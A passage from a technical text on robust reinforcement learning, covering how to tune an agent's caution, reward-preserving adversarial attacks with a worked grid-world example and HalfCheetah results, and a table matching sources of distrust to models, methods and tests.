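An agent with too little caution can have a good average return but occasionally suffer large losses. If the agent is too cautious, its worst results may look fine, but it refuses to move, always takes the safe option or acts the same way whatever it observes. A wrongly set κ can cause either problem. If increasing caution lowers the undisturbed return without improving the return under attack, the designer has made the agent too cautious.

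An agent can also adjust its level of caution during play. In the push example, it could recalculate the upper limit after every move and move along the edge once the limit fell below 0.2%. One push in 1,500 moves would raise the limit to about 0.3%, and the agent would move back up a row. Li and Huang's poker agent likewise changes its play only as evidence builds up.

This has several weaknesses. If the agent checks its limit after every move, an ordinary 95% limit will be wrong more than 5% of the time, so it needs one that stays valid under repeated checking. An attacker can behave well until the agent becomes less cautious. If pushes occur only at the edge, an agent on the top row learns nothing about them and may stay there forever. In 2022, Xu and colleagues wrote that choosing a suitable set of possible worlds and updating it from incoming data were both open problems.

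### When the adversary leaves nothing to learn

As Pinto and colleagues warned, too strong an adversary can stop an agent from learning its task. If an adversary can push the agent off the cliff on every move, every route leads to a fall, and the agent can't tell from the rewards which route is better. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, January 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. If the agent can go around the bridge without losing much reward, a strong attack near it teaches the agent to do so. If the bridge is the only way across, the same attack makes the task impossible. In the paper's grid world, an agent trained by standard robust planning with a large set of possible worlds avoided the path to the goal.

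Their remedy limits the adversary by how much return it leaves the agent. For every state s and action a, an attack must satisfy

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [Q(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)].

Here Q is the best value the agent can achieve without an attack, Q_worst the best it can achieve under the strongest attack, and Q_attack the best it can achieve under a given attack. If α is 0.6, Q_attack must exceed Q_worst by at least 60% of the difference between Q and Q_worst. A higher α makes the agent less cautious.

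Suppose the strongest attack lowers the value of the edge route from −13 to −40 and that of the top row from −17 to −20. With α = 0.6, the adversary may reduce them only to −23.8 and −18.2, so the agent chooses the top row. With α = 0.9, the limits are −15.7 and −17.3, and it chooses the edge. In general, if the adversary does all the harm it is allowed to do, the agent prefers the safer route when

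gain in the worst case > α / (1 − α) × loss without an attack.

The top row gains 20 in the worst case and loses 4 without an attack, so the agent switches at an α of about 0.83.

The designer still has to choose the size of the strongest attack. If that attack can reduce both routes to −200, the limits at α = 0.6 are −87.8 for the edge and −90.2 for the top row, so the agent takes the edge. Schott and colleagues prove more generally that when the strongest attack removes all differences in value, the agent can learn to recover from disturbances, but its best route is the same as without any attack.

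Exact values are not available for a robot, so a neural network estimates the return for each state and attack size. The program tries 40 sizes and finds the largest one for which the estimated return still meets the requirement. This limit depends on the state, so the attack can be weak where the robot is about to fall and strong where it can easily recover. The program then picks a random size, usually below the limit but occasionally above it so that the network also learns about stronger attacks. The estimates use a slowly updated copy of the agent and improve as the agent learns.

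Schott and colleagues tested the method on a simulated HalfCheetah with false observations. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across a wide range of attack sizes, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained with a single attack size resisted attacks of that size but not attacks that were much smaller or larger. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, but the agent with α = 0.6 earned more reward at every attack size and without an attack.

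The evidence is promising but limited to one robot, with three training runs per setting. The attacks followed the networks' gradients, so the results do not show how the agent would cope with a learned adversary. The paper leaves attacks on the robot's physics to future work, although the bridge and the grid world illustrate that problem.

### Which test for which distrust

The table matches the main reasons for caution with the models and methods covered so far. An agent with several reasons for caution needs all the corresponding tests, and some runs that combine the disturbances.

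| What the designer distrusts | Model | Method | Main failure | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, in a known world | MDP with a risk measure | CVaR with the level carried along | The agent recalculates and abandons its plan | Many episodes, with the worst fraction reported |
| The agent's knowledge of the world | Set of possible models, with or without probabilities | k-of-N, robust planning, domain randomisation | All the models share an error, or the set is so large that the agent gives up | Conditions beyond the trained range, and undisturbed return |
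| Observations | POMDP if error rates are known, otherwise state-adversarial MDP | Belief tracking, smoothness penalty, ATLA | The attack lies outside the perturbation set | Learned attacks, and false images that look plausible |
| Control over actions | MDP with an override probability | Q(κ), training with takeovers | The assumed override rate is wrong | Override rates far below and above the assumed one |
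| Opponents | Zero-sum Markov game | Equilibrium play, restricted responses with a budget | A weakness that ordinary opponents never find | An adversary trained against the frozen agent |
| Partners who make mistakes | Markov game with shared or partly shared rewards | Forgiveness, risk-averse training | The agent withdraws from joint work | Cross-play with unfamiliar partners |
| Partners who may be saboteurs | Game with hidden Byzantine agents | Beliefs about partners, cross-checked messages | A saboteur behaves well until the stakes are high | Sabotage that begins late |
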